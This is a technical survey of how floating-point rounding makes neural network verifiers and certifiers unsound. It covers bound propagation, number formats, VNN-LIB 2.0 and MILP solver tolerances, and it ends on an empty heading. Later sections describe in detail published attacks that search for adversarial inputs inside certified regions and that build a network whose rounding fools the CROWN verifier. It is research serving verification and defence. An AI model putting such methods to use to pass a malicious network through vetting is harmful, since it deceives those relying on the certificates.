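# Floating-point unsoundness in neural network verifiers and certifiers

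## What does a neural network verifier prove, and where does rounding enter?

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a property of the outputs, and tries to prove mathematically that the property holds for every input in the set. Testing can only sample the set, so proof matters where a rare failure could do serious harm. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), the field's oldest benchmark is a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. One of its properties is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing.

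Most of these proofs concern a network that computes with real numbers. In practice, both the network and the verifier use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so the result of almost every operation is rounded. The errors are usually tiny, but a proof must hold without exception, and researchers have found cases in which a verifier reports a property as proved while the running network violates it.

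### The verification problem

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes a property as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition that the output must meet whenever the input meets the precondition. The most studied property of this form is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, such as a photograph, if it assigns the same class to every input x′ within a small distance ε of x. The size of the perturbation x′ − x is usually measured by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any pixel, or the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line length of the change.

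A classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest. Robustness therefore comes down to the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. Writing m(x′) for the margin that the class predicted at x has at the input x′, the property reads

m(x′) > 0 for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Jia and Rinard (2020) use this form in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, which turns verification into a minimisation problem. The verifier looks for the smallest margin in the region, or a guaranteed lower bound on it, and checks the sign. The result is a proof of robustness, a counterexample or no conclusion, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1, −1 and 0 respectively. Certifiers are similar, but usually return a certified radius, the claimed distance within which no perturbation changes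 the predicted class.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if, given enough time, it reports every true property as proved. A program can easily have one of these qualities without proving anything. For example, a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. As Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World*, a program that searches for adversarial examples by running the network, and answers "robust" whenever it finds none, is complete.

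Soundness is also relative to a particular network. The weights define a mathematical function, the real-valued network. The deployed network is the program that runs, with its number format, order of operations, libraries and hardware. A verifier can be sound for the real-valued network and unsound for the deployed one. Users are unlikely to notice a false "proved" because it comes with no input to test, whereas anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it.

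### How verifiers compute their bounds

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the methods differ. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons that apply the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a):

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2).

Class A has the score h1 and class B has the score h2 + 0.5. At the input (0.5, 0.4), the scores are 0.9 and 0.6, so the network predicts A with a margin of 0.3. The verification problem is to determine whether the margin stays positive when each input varies by up to 0.1.

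Interval bound propagation pushes ranges through the network layer by layer. The inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.5], so their sum lies in [0.7, 1.1] and their difference in [0.4 − 0.5, 0.6 − 0.3] = [−0.1, 0.3]. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the ends of each range gives h1 in [0.7, 1.1] and h2 in [0, 0.3]. The score of A is then at least 0.7 and the score of B at most 0.8. This gives a lower bound of −0.1 on the margin, so the verifier can't tell whether the property holds. It does hold, because the smallest margin in the region is 0.1. Interval bound propagation misses this because it bounds each neuron separately. The score of A is 0.7 only when x1 is 0.4, but the score of B is 0.8 only when x1 is 0.6, so the two can't occur together.

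Linear bound propagation keeps the relation by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the inputs and substituting numbers only at the end. Here h1 equals x1 + x2 exactly, because that sum is always positive. The other neuron may be on or off, because its input x1 − x2 ranges over [−0.1, 0.3]. Over that range the ReLU curve lies on or below the straight line joining its end points, so h2 ≤ 0.75(x1 − x2) + 0.075. Substituting this bound shows that the margin is at least 0.25x1 + 1.75x2 − 0.575. The smallest value of this lower bound is 0.05, at x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.3, so the margin is always positive and the proof succeeds.

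Zonotopes represent similar information by writing each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms, each between −1 and 1. Different neurons can share terms. The inputs become 0.5 + 0.1e1 and 0.4 + 0.1e2. A ReLU that may be on or off adds a new term, e3, to cover the error of approximating it by a line. With the approximation in Albarghouthi's textbook, the margin is 0.2875 + 0.025e1 + 0.175e2 − 0.0375e3, which again cannot fall below 0.05.

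Solver-based methods encode the network without approximation. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is optimisation under linear constraints where some variables must be integers. Suppose a stands for x1 − x2, and a variable d, which can only be 0 or 1, records whether the neuron h2 is on. The constraints h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ a, h2 ≤ 0.3d and h2 ≤ a + 0.1(1 − d) force h2 = a when d is 1 and h2 = 0 when d is 0. A solver that minimises the margin under these constraints finds the true minimum, 0.1. The constants 0.3 and 0.1 come from the interval bounds, so a mistake in the bounds carries over into the encoding. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers instead work on logical formulas, such as "if a > 0 then h2 = a, and if a ≤ 0 then h2 = 0". They add the negation of the property and search for values that satisfy all the formulas at once. If no such values exist, the property holds.

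Branch and bound splits a problem until quickly computed bounds can decide every part. In the example, one split on the neuron h2 is enough, because the margin is 2x2 − 0.5, at least 0.1, when h2 is on, and x1 + x2 − 0.5, at least 0.2, when it is off. The number of cases can double with every undecided neuron, and verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so much of the engineering goes into tighter bounds and faster hardware. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) place the verifier α,β-CROWN first among the thirteen tools they list. It combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, and adds a MILP formulation for smaller networks. It runs in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point.

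In exact arithmetic all of these methods are sound. For ReLU networks the solver encodings and branch and bound are complete as well.

### Floating-point numbers

The IEEE 754 standard has governed floating-point arithmetic since 1985. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, define a binary floating-point number as M × 2^(e − p + 1). The significand M is an integer of at most p binary digits, with a sign, and the exponent e lies in a fixed range. The precision p is the same at every scale, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow, doubling at each power of two. Four formats matter for neural networks:

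| Format | Precision p | Exponent range | Unit roundoff u | Largest finite number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 (double precision) | 53 | −1022 to 1023 | 2^-53 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-16 | 1.8 × 10^308 |
| float32 (single precision) | 24 | −126 to 127 | 2^-24 ≈ 6.0 × 10^-8 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| float16 | 11 | −14 to 15 | 2^-11 ≈ 4.9 × 10^-4 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | −126 to 127 | 2^-8 ≈ 3.9 × 10^-3 | 3.4 × 10^38 |

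Float32 is the de facto standard in TensorFlow and PyTorch. Bfloat16, which Intel specified in 2018, has the same exponent range as float32 but a third of the precision. Training is more sensitive to range than to precision, according to experiments at Google that Boldo and colleagues cite.

The sum or product of two floating-point numbers usually has too many digits for the format. For the basic operations IEEE 754 requires correct rounding: the result must be the one obtained by computing exactly and then rounding once. (For a set of more complicated functions, such as the exponential, the standard only recommends this.) By default the computer rounds to the nearest representable number, and in a tie it takes the one with the even significand. Barring overflow and underflow, one operation then satisfies

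computed result = exact result × (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

where u = 2^-p is the unit roundoff. Directed rounding always goes down, or always up. Its relative error can reach 2u, but its direction is certain. A program that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up therefore gets an interval that is sure to contain the exact result.

In single precision, evaluating 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right gives 0 instead of 1. The representable numbers just above 2^24 are two apart, so 2^24 + 1 falls halfway between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, and the tie rule rounds it down to 2^24. Double precision represents 2^24 + 1 exactly and gives 1. With directed rounding in single precision, the sum lies in [2^24, 2^24 + 2] and the final result in [0, 2], which is wide but contains the right answer.

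The result also depends on the order of the terms, and the same sum rearranged as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in single precision. Szász and colleagues build test cases with larger discrepancies from sums such as 512 ones together with 2^24 and −2^24. The result is 512 if the ones are added first, but 0 if 2^24 comes first and −2^24 last, because each 1 is then lost to rounding as it is added. A neuron computes a long sum of this kind, although with ordinary weights the errors are far smaller.

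### Three places where rounding enters

Rounding can falsify a certificate through the verifier's own arithmetic, through the deployed network's inference, or through the statement of the property.

If the small network above used 0.6 instead of 0.5 as the constant in the score of B, the two scores would be equal at x2 = 0.3. The margin there would be exactly zero, so the network would not be robust. A branch-and-bound verifier that works in double precision, rounding to nearest, computes the lower end of x2 as 0.4 − 0.1. Because these constants have no exact binary form, it gets 0.30000000000000004. Doubling that and subtracting 0.6 gives a lower bound on the margin of about 1.1 × 10^-16, which is positive, so the verifier wrongly reports a proof of robustness. Practical tools can make the same kind of error. Jia and Rinard observe that the SMT solvers used for neural networks reason in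 inexact floating point for speed, and that MILP solvers typically work in floating point directly.

Even if a verifier computes exactly, the deployed network still rounds during inference. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that a formally verified certifier using exact rational arithmetic issued false certificates because the network ran in floating point. The floating-point result also depends on the implementation. Jia and Rinard ran the first layer of a digit classifier through five PyTorch implementations of the same operation, two for CPUs and three for GPUs, and generally found different numerical errors in each. Cordeiro and colleagues note that ONNX, the file format from which verifiers usually read a network, does not fix the order of operations.

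Rounding can also break a mathematical property that a verifier relies on. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation function x / (1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in its 32-bit implementation. Interval propagation evaluates a function that never decreases only at the two ends of an input range, as with ReLU above, so for SoftSign it can miss values that the program produces for inputs in between.

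Rounding can alter the input set, the norm and the comparison of scores in the statement of the property. The real-valued input set contains points that no computer can feed to the network, and its boundary moves when a program rounds ε to store it. The single-precision number nearest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, so a region with that radius is slightly too large. Checking whether a point lies inside the region can also introduce rounding errors. The ℓ∞ norm needs only one subtraction per pixel and a maximum, so these errors do not accumulate. Even so, Jia and Rinard required their adversarial images to pass the check in both single and double precision. The ℓ2 norm adds up squares over all the pixels, and a rounded sum can put a point on the wrong side of the boundary.

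Rounding can change the result of comparing two scores that are nearly tied. A margin that is slightly negative in the real-valued network can round to zero in the deployed one, and whether zero counts as a violation depends on whether the specification uses "greater than" or "at least". Ladner and colleagues warn that relaxing the constraints with a tolerance to handle such cases changes the problem, because a property that holds as stated can fail under the looser constraints, so two verifiers could give opposite answers and both be right.

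## Is the certificate about the real-valued network or the deployed program?

A proof about a trained network can apply to the real-valued network, a single floating-point program with a fixed order of operations, the set of all programs that a platform may run for that network, or an integer network made by rounding the original's weights. A property proved for one of these may not hold for another.

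### How a proof fails on a different target

Suppose a network's margin at the input x is x + 256 − 256 − 0.5, an exaggerated case of the cancellation that occurs inside a neuron's sum. At x = 1 the real-valued network has a margin of 0.5. Now suppose a program evaluates the same expression from left to right in bfloat16, rounding after every operation. The bfloat16 numbers just above 256 are two apart, so 257 is a tie and rounds to 256. Subtracting 256 and then 0.5 gives a margin of −0.5. A verifier can therefore correctly prove that the real-valued network's margin is positive when the program's margin is negative. The reverse can also happen, since swapping the two classes flips both signs.

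Other programs for the same network give 0.5. One computes 256 − 256 first. Another keeps the left-to-right order but runs on an accelerator that adds in float32 and rounds to bfloat16 only at the end. So a proof about one program does not cover the others the platform may run, even when the weights and storage format are the same. Going from a proof about every program the platform may run to a claim about one of them is the only step between the four targets that needs no further argument.

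An integer network stores each weight as a whole number of steps of a fixed size. Suppose class A has the score 0.3x1 + 0.3x2 and class B has the score 0.4x1 + 0.15x2. At the input (1, 1) the scores are 0.6 and 0.55, so A wins. With a step of 0.25, A's weights round to 1 and 1 steps, and B's round to 2 and 1. The integer scores are then 2 and 3, so B wins. Integer networks used in practice usually have finer steps, but they still need their own proof.

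Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless the running total hits a limit. When an 8-bit total is capped at 127, for example, 127 + 1 − 1 gives 126, but 127 − 1 + 1 gives 127. A proof about an integer network can therefore hold on many platforms if they all handle such cases identically. ML Platform's *TOSA Specification*, which defines basic operations for machine-learning hardware, sets out how each operator handles saturation, scaling and range in integer networks. Cordeiro and colleagues list integer programming and SMT solvers that reason about individual bits as the main approaches to the proof itself, which needs different tools.

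### A formal definition of the deployed network

Szász and colleagues define the deployed network in a way that covers both a single program and a whole platform. They write the real-valued network as f(x; θ), where θ stands for the parameters, and add a final layer that subtracts each class's score from the score of the class predicted at the original input x*. Robustness on a set D of inputs around x* then means that no output is negative:

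f(x; θ) ≥ 0 for every x in D.

The deployed network is r(x; θ, E). The environment E includes every detail of the number format, the hardware, the software optimisations and the order of operations, as well as any randomness in them. The input x must belong to X, the set of inputs that E can represent. The value of r is a set, which contains every output that occurs with a probability above zero. In the bfloat16 example, on a platform that may add in either order, r(1) is {−0.5, 0.5}. The statement to prove becomes

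z ≥ 0 for every x in D ∩ X and every z in r(x; θ, E).

The probabilities don't matter, since a single negative output, however rare, makes the statement false. In a deterministic environment, the set has one element, and the definition reduces to one program.

The restriction to X can make a property easier to satisfy. No bfloat16 number lies between 1 and 1.0078125, so a bfloat16 network with one input satisfies every property on the interval [1.001, 1.007], whatever the real-valued network does there. The outputs have gaps as well. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) points out that a floating-point network can at best match a rounded version of its target function.

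Rounding can create ties between class scores, which changes which inputs satisfy the property. Suppose the predicted class has a score of 256 and its rival a score of 256 + 1. The real margin is −1, which violates the property. In bfloat16 the rival's score rounds to 256, so the margin is 0 and the property holds. A representable input can therefore be safe for the deployed network but unsafe for the real-valued one.

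A strict inequality, which requires a margin above zero, has the opposite problem. If the predicted class scores 256 + 1 and its rival 256, the real margin is 1 but the deployed margin is 0, so a property that is true of the real-valued network fails in the deployed program. Murray nevertheless uses the strict form, whose guarantee does not depend on how the program breaks ties.

Szász and colleagues use these definitions to distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the real-valued network, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output in r. In the example above, the interval [0.4, 0.6] contains the real output of 0.5 but not the deployed output of −0.5. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness and support this with attacks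 on existing verifiers.

A proof can fail even for a program with only one possible order of operations. Szász and colleagues' explanation is therefore too narrow, because it attributes the problem to changes in the order of operations and not to rounding errors themselves.

### Properties that do not survive rounding

SoftSign, the function x / (1 + |x|) mentioned earlier, is an example. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives two 32-bit inputs at which the computed value falls as the input rises:

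| Input | Computed 1 + x | Computed SoftSign |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.93749994 |

The float32 numbers above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it. The exact sum 16.00000286 falls halfway between two of them, and the tie rule rounds it up. This makes the denominator too large, so the computed quotient falls by about 6 × 10^-8, although the exact quotient rises by about 1 × 10^-8. The calculation has one addition and one division, so reordering plays no part.

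The failure is small, and a slightly weaker property avoids it. The two roundings change any SoftSign value by less than 2 × 10^-7, so "SoftSign never falls by more than 10^-6" is true of both the mathematical function and the program. But the specification has to include this allowance, and in a full network the allowance has to cover the errors of all the layers.

Rounding also breaks Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. In real arithmetic, x + 256 − 256 equals x, so two outputs never differ by more than their inputs. In bfloat16, working from left to right, the input 1 gives 0, but the next representable input, 1.0078125, gives 2, because 257.0078125 is just past halfway between 256 and 258 and rounds up. Murray observes that rounding can move a network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's certifier therefore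 applies its Lipschitz constant only to the real-valued network and accounts for rounding separately.

### The implementation gap

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the verified model and the running one. Developers convert a trained network to an ONNX file, the verifier proves a property of the network in that file, and most publications implicitly assume that the proof extends to the original. There is no translation from the file back to the original program. The conversion is also largely manual and unverified, so it can introduce errors unrelated to rounding.

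The software that runs the network may merge layers, split the work across processors, or choose a different convolution algorithm from one run to the next. Mathematical libraries also differ in how they round functions such as the exponential. The ONNX documentation does not specify these details. When Cordeiro and colleagues checked it, it described the convolution operator in one sentence, without a mathematical definition.

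They also cite accuracy differences of 2.9% and 6% between platforms. The first comes from repeating a training run and the second from a whole image pipeline, including camera noise, so neither measures how much rounding changes a trained network's output.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) sort the missing details into four levels in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*. They work at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, where engineers must show that a network on board an aircraft behaves like the one they tested.

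| Level | What the description of the network specifies |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical function |
| SL1 | The number formats, and the result when a value is out of range |
| SL2 | The order of all elementary operations, and the approximations for functions such as the exponential |
| SL3 | The registers and arithmetic units, and the rounding mode, which together determine every bit of the output |

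They place ONNX at SL0 because it records the number formats but not what happens when a value is out of range, which SL1 requires. A verifier that reads only an ONNX file therefore cannot determine which floating-point program it should verify.

### Number types in VNN-LIB 2.0

The property usually comes in a separate file written in the VNN-LIB language. Users of version 1.0 could not state which kind of numbers they meant. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a replacement that lets them do so, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out its formal basis.

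In the new version, a query declares a type such as float32 or int32 for each input and output of a network. A float32 input ranges only over float32 numbers, which corresponds to the restriction to X above. Comparisons and sums cannot mix types. Even adding a float16 number to a float32 number is an error, although float16 numbers convert to float32 exactly.

There is also a type called real, which a query must use throughout if it uses it at all. An author who chooses it explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a real-valued function and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the deployed program. Roy and colleagues did not want to declare the many existing real-valued verifiers non-compliant, and they present the type as a route towards floating-point verification.

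VNN-LIB 2.0 can refer to two copies of the same network, so a user can ask for inputs x1 ≤ x2 at which the first copy's output is larger than the second's. For a network that consists of a single SoftSign, the correct answer depends on the type. The query has no solution if the type is real, but 15 and 15.00000286 are a solution if the type is float32 and SoftSign is implemented as described above.

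Declaring float32 still does not determine which program is being verified, because VNN-LIB relies on the model format to define what a network means, and ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group has been preparing a safety-related version of ONNX since 2024. According to Jenn, in *SONNX*, the group aims to define models precisely and unambiguously. Roy and colleagues report that the group has not announced a release date. The semantics that Roy and colleagues propose assigns a single function to each model, so it offers no direct way to state that a property holds for every order of operations.

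### The case for verifying the real-valued network

The main argument for a real-valued proof is that it is portable. A proof about one exact program may no longer hold when the compiler, library or processor changes. Valot and colleagues considered reproducing the training software's behaviour bit for bit, but rejected this because it would take a great deal of effort and be valid only for one version of software that changes regularly. A network's developer may also not know which devices will run it. Another argument is that real-valued verifiers handle much larger networks than tools that analyse program code.

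Extending a real-valued proof to a platform requires a bound on the difference between the real-valued network and the deployed one. If the real margin is at least g throughout a region, and no deployed score differs from its real value by more than ε, then the deployed margin is at least g − 2ε. One proof then covers every program that meets the bound. In the two-neuron network from the previous section, the smallest margin is 0.1. Rounding changes its scores by less than 10^-7 in float32 and less than 0.005 in bfloat16, so the network is robust in both formats.

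Cordeiro and colleagues consider this route to be as acceptable as verifying the program itself. Murray's certifier takes this route. Its rounding bound covers all representable inputs and any order of summing the products in a neuron, but not fused operations or the special arithmetic of some accelerators.

Valot and colleagues apply the same reasoning to accuracy requirements. For a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, their strictest requirement allows the on-board output to differ from the original by at most 0.008. Over 4,288 test samples, the largest difference was 7 × 10^-7 for float32 on an embedded processor. In simulation, it was 0.003 for float16 and 0.0004 for 16-bit integers. Bfloat16 and 12-bit integers failed the requirement, each with a largest difference of 0.02. These sampled differences do not bound the error over all inputs, and Valot and colleagues leave a sound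 proof of the limit to future work.

The argument fails when the real margin is smaller than 2ε. This matters most for complete verifiers, because they can certify a region where the margin falls almost to zero.

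## How can a complete verifier certify an input that has an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input inside the region under test that the network assigns to a different class. A complete verifier should never certify a region that contains one. But this guarantee depends on the verifier's solver, and most solvers use floating-point arithmetic and tolerate small errors.

### The encoding of a ReLU

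Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, introduced MIPVerify, a MILP verifier that later became the main target of attacks. It encodes each ReLU in the same way as the MILP example in the first section. For a neuron with input a, output h, a negative lower bound l on a and a positive upper bound u, the four constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ a − l(1 − d).

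where the binary variable d is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. MIPVerify then adds the condition that some other class has a higher score than the original one. If the solver reports that no values satisfy all the constraints, the input is certified.

A ReLU that is always on or always off needs no binary variable. One classifier that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 4,804 ReLUs, but only about 121 per image could be either on or off.

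*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the encoding is exact for single neurons and whole networks if the bounds l and u are valid. MIPVerify computes these bounds in floating point, first by interval arithmetic and then, where necessary, by solving linear programs. If rounding makes u slightly too small, the constraints exclude some values that the neuron can take, and the solver cannot find a counterexample that depends on them.

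### Solver tolerances

MIPVerify's developers ran it with Gurobi, a commercial solver. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver by default treats a constraint as satisfied if the violation is at most 10^-6, and a variable as an integer if its value is within 10^-5 of the nearest integer. These tolerances are absolute, so they don't scale with the numbers in a constraint.

Suppose a neuron's input is −2, so its true output is 0, but the verifier only has the crude bounds −1,000,000 and 1,000,000. The solver may set d to 0.00001, which counts as 0. The third constraint then becomes h ≤ 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10, and the fourth becomes h ≤ −2 + 999,990. The solver can therefore accept any output up to 10. The error shrinks in proportion to the bounds:

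| Bounds on the neuron's input | Largest output the solver can accept (true output 0) |
|---|---|
| ±1,000,000 | 10 |
| ±1,000 | 0.01 |
| ±10 | 0.0001 |

The constraint tolerance can add as much as 10^-6 to each figure. Constraints with such large constants, called big-M constraints, often cause instability. Gurobi warns that a stricter integrality tolerance reduces the problem but cannot remove it.

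Tight bounds also make the solver faster. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced each neuron's two bounds with −M and M, where M is the larger of their absolute values, the mean time per image rose from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds.

Loosening the constraints adds solutions, so by itself it leads to false counterexamples, which a user can detect by running the network on them. The solver produces a false proof only if it overestimates the smallest margin or misses a real solution.

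The solver's optimality tolerance can make it overestimate the minimum margin. By default, the solver may stop when increasing a variable would improve the objective by no more than 10^-6 per unit. Suppose the margin is 0.1 − 0.0000005z, where z is the output of a neuron and lies between 0 and 1,000,000. The true minimum is −0.4, but the tolerance allows the solver to stop at z = 0 and report a minimum of 0.1. A real solver would probably simplify such a small problem and get it right. If z could only reach 100, the same tolerance would allow an error of at most 0.0001.

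Gurobi also gives an example in which the solver fails to find a solution that exists. Randomly rescaling the variables of a test problem by factors of up to 10^8 produces a mathematically equivalent problem. The solver found the optimum of the original but reported that the rescaled version was "infeasible or unbounded". A verifier that took a wrong "infeasible" to mean that no counterexample exists would issue a false proof.

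Near the boundary, the answer can depend on the path the solver takes. For example, the equation x + 10^8·y = −1 has no solution with x and y both nonnegative. If the solver sets y to 0, it gets x = −1 and correctly rejects that point. If it sets x to 0, it gets y = −10^-8, which is within the tolerance, so it wrongly accepts that point.

Splitting a large constant into small factors does not help. In another of Gurobi's examples, six successive constraints each multiply by 10, so a violation of 10^-6 at the start, which the solver accepts, becomes an error of 1 at the end. A deep network is also a chain of multiplications, so an error the solver tolerates in an early layer can grow before it reaches the scores.

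Gurobi acknowledges in an older manual page, *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning*, that it cannot prove mathematically that a MILP solution is optimal. Exact and safely rounded MILP solvers existed by 2020, but Jia and Rinard noted that they were slow and that nobody had applied them to neural networks.

### Certified inputs with almost no margin

Jia and Rinard proved that the smallest margin in a certified region can be arbitrarily small, so errors of this size can matter.

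Choose a class t, and let f(x) be the smallest margin of class t anywhere in the region around x. If the network is continuous, so is f. The function f is positive at an input that the network robustly classifies as t, and negative at an input that it assigns to another class. On the straight line between these two inputs, f takes every value in between, including arbitrarily small positive values. The real-valued network is therefore robust at some input where its smallest margin is below 10^-9, for example. The argument only requires that the network is robust for t somewhere and does not assign every input to t.

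The proof does not guarantee that this input is a floating-point number, so an attacker still has to search for a suitable one. Other researchers had already seen occasional wrong results from MIPVerify and from Reluplex, an SMT-based verifier, but Jia and Rinard were the first to look for such errors systematically.

### The three steps of the search

The attacker cannot change the network but can feed it any input. The attacker starts the search from a natural image that the verifier certifies and targets one particular program that runs the network.

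The first step dims the image to the edge of certification by multiplying every pixel by the same number between 0 and 1. A binary search between the original image and a black one looks for two brightness levels less than 10^-7 apart, where the verifier certifies the higher and rejects the lower. The solver often becomes extremely slow near this edge. When it exceeds a time limit, the search divides the remaining range into 16 intervals instead of two.

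The second step finds the worst perturbation of the dimmed image. The verifier produces an image only when it refutes a property, so Jia and Rinard made the property harder to satisfy by requiring the margin to exceed a threshold. Another binary search finds two thresholds less than 10^-7 apart, where the verifier certifies the lower and returns a counterexample for the higher. If the verifier is correct, the margin of this counterexample is within 10^-7 of the smallest in the region. But both searches go down to differences ten times smaller than Gurobi's default constraint tolerance, so the solver's answers are not reliable at this scale.

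The third step searches for an adversarial example among the floating-point images close to the worst perturbation. It adds random noise of at most 2 × 10^-7 to one small patch at a time and moves back any pixel that leaves the permitted region. It then runs the target program and keeps the change if the computed margin falls. By default, the search makes 1,000 passes over the image.

Very small changes to an input hardly affect the real-valued network, but they make the computed scores fluctuate. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by up to 10^-6, the computed scores varied erratically. No ReLU switched on or off, so the real-valued network was linear over that range and the fluctuations came from rounding. The fluctuations differ between programs, so each program needs its own search for adversarial examples.

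### Results against MIPVerify

Jia and Rinard trained two small convolutional networks to resist adversarial examples. One classifies MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the other CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the perturbations could change each pixel by up to 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR10. For each dataset they randomly chose 32 images that MIPVerify had certified, and attacked five PyTorch implementations of convolution. They found adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases:

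| Implementation of convolution | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, CPU | 2 | 16 |
| PyTorch's default, CPU | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication, GPU | 1 | 7 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication, GPU | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd, GPU | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm fared worst because it has larger rounding errors than the others. A convolution slides a small filter over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Winograd's method saves multiplications by first combining pixels with each other and weights with each other. In a simple one-dimensional version, with pixels p0 to p3 and weights w0 to w2, it needs four multiplications instead of six to compute two neighbouring outputs. The first output should be p0w0 + p1w1 + p2w2, and the algorithm computes it as

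(p0 − p2)w0 + (p1 + p2)(w0 + w1 + w2)/2 + (p2 − p1)(w0 − w1 + w2)/2.

In exact arithmetic, the two expressions are equal because the −p2w0 in the first product cancels against terms in the other two. In floating point, the program rounds the products before adding them, so the cancellation leaves an error.

The certificates may still be false in the 238 cases where the search failed. Jia and Rinard attribute these failures to the second step, which sometimes ended far from the boundary because the solver timed out or the verifier's arithmetic differed from the program's. One starting image had a margin of 3.7. The third step succeeded in all 35 cases that started with a margin below 8.3 × 10^-7, and in 18 of these the starting image was already adversarial. The largest starting margin in a successful search was 3.2 × 10^-4.

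The experiment does not separate the verifier's errors from the program's, and some of the 82 certificates may be correct for the real-valued network. The program's rounding matters, because the success rate varied widely between the five implementations even though the certificates were the same for all of them.

### An incomplete verifier and a network built to fool it

Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bound propagation. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, while MIPVerify certified all the dimmed ones. CROWN's loose bounds protected it from rounding error here. In the two-neuron network from the first section, linear bounds gave a lower bound of 0.05 on the margin, when the true minimum was 0.1. An incomplete verifier like this usually stops certifying inputs before the true margin becomes small enough for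 rounding to matter.

This protection disappears if the attacker can choose the network's weights, as might happen when a company uses a verifier to vet a network from an untrusted supplier. Jia and Rinard built a small network with random weights and carefully chosen biases. Throughout the region around the input, every hidden ReLU is on except the last, whose input has a maximum of exactly zero in real arithmetic, so it is always off. The first class's score is the output of this last neuron, and the second class's score is the constant 10^-7, so in real arithmetic the second class wins by 10^-7 throughout the region.

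CROWN certified the network. Its bounds are loose only where a ReLU may be on or off, and this network has no such neurons. But when the program runs, rounding can push the last neuron's input above 10^-7, and the network then predicts the first class. The attack started from the perturbation that maximises this input in exact arithmetic, then applied the same random search with 10,000 passes. It found adversarial examples for all five implementations.

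The attack exploits the way verifiers merge layers. A ReLU that is always on has no effect, so a verifier can combine the layers on either side of it:

W2(W1x + b1) + b2 = (W2W1)x + (W2b1 + b2).

Merging layers leaves fewer nonlinear neurons to analyse, which verifiers typically need for reasonable speed. The merged and separate layers are equal in real arithmetic but round differently. Suppose one layer adds 256 to its input and the next subtracts 256. The merged layer adds 0, so an input of 1 gives 1. A bfloat16 program that runs the layers separately rounds 257 to 256, then subtracts 256 and outputs 0. The verifier's bounds therefore apply to a calculation that the program never performs.

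An attacker can disguise a score difference of 10^-7, which would otherwise look suspicious. Jia and Rinard suggest multiplying the scores by 10^7 and limiting them to between −2 and 2, which makes them look ordinary and magnifies the rounding error to the same scale. The attacker can also split the factor of 10^7 between several layers that each multiply by 10. Requiring a fixed minimum margin therefore gives no guarantee against a network that an attacker designed.

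### Large violations hidden by the solver

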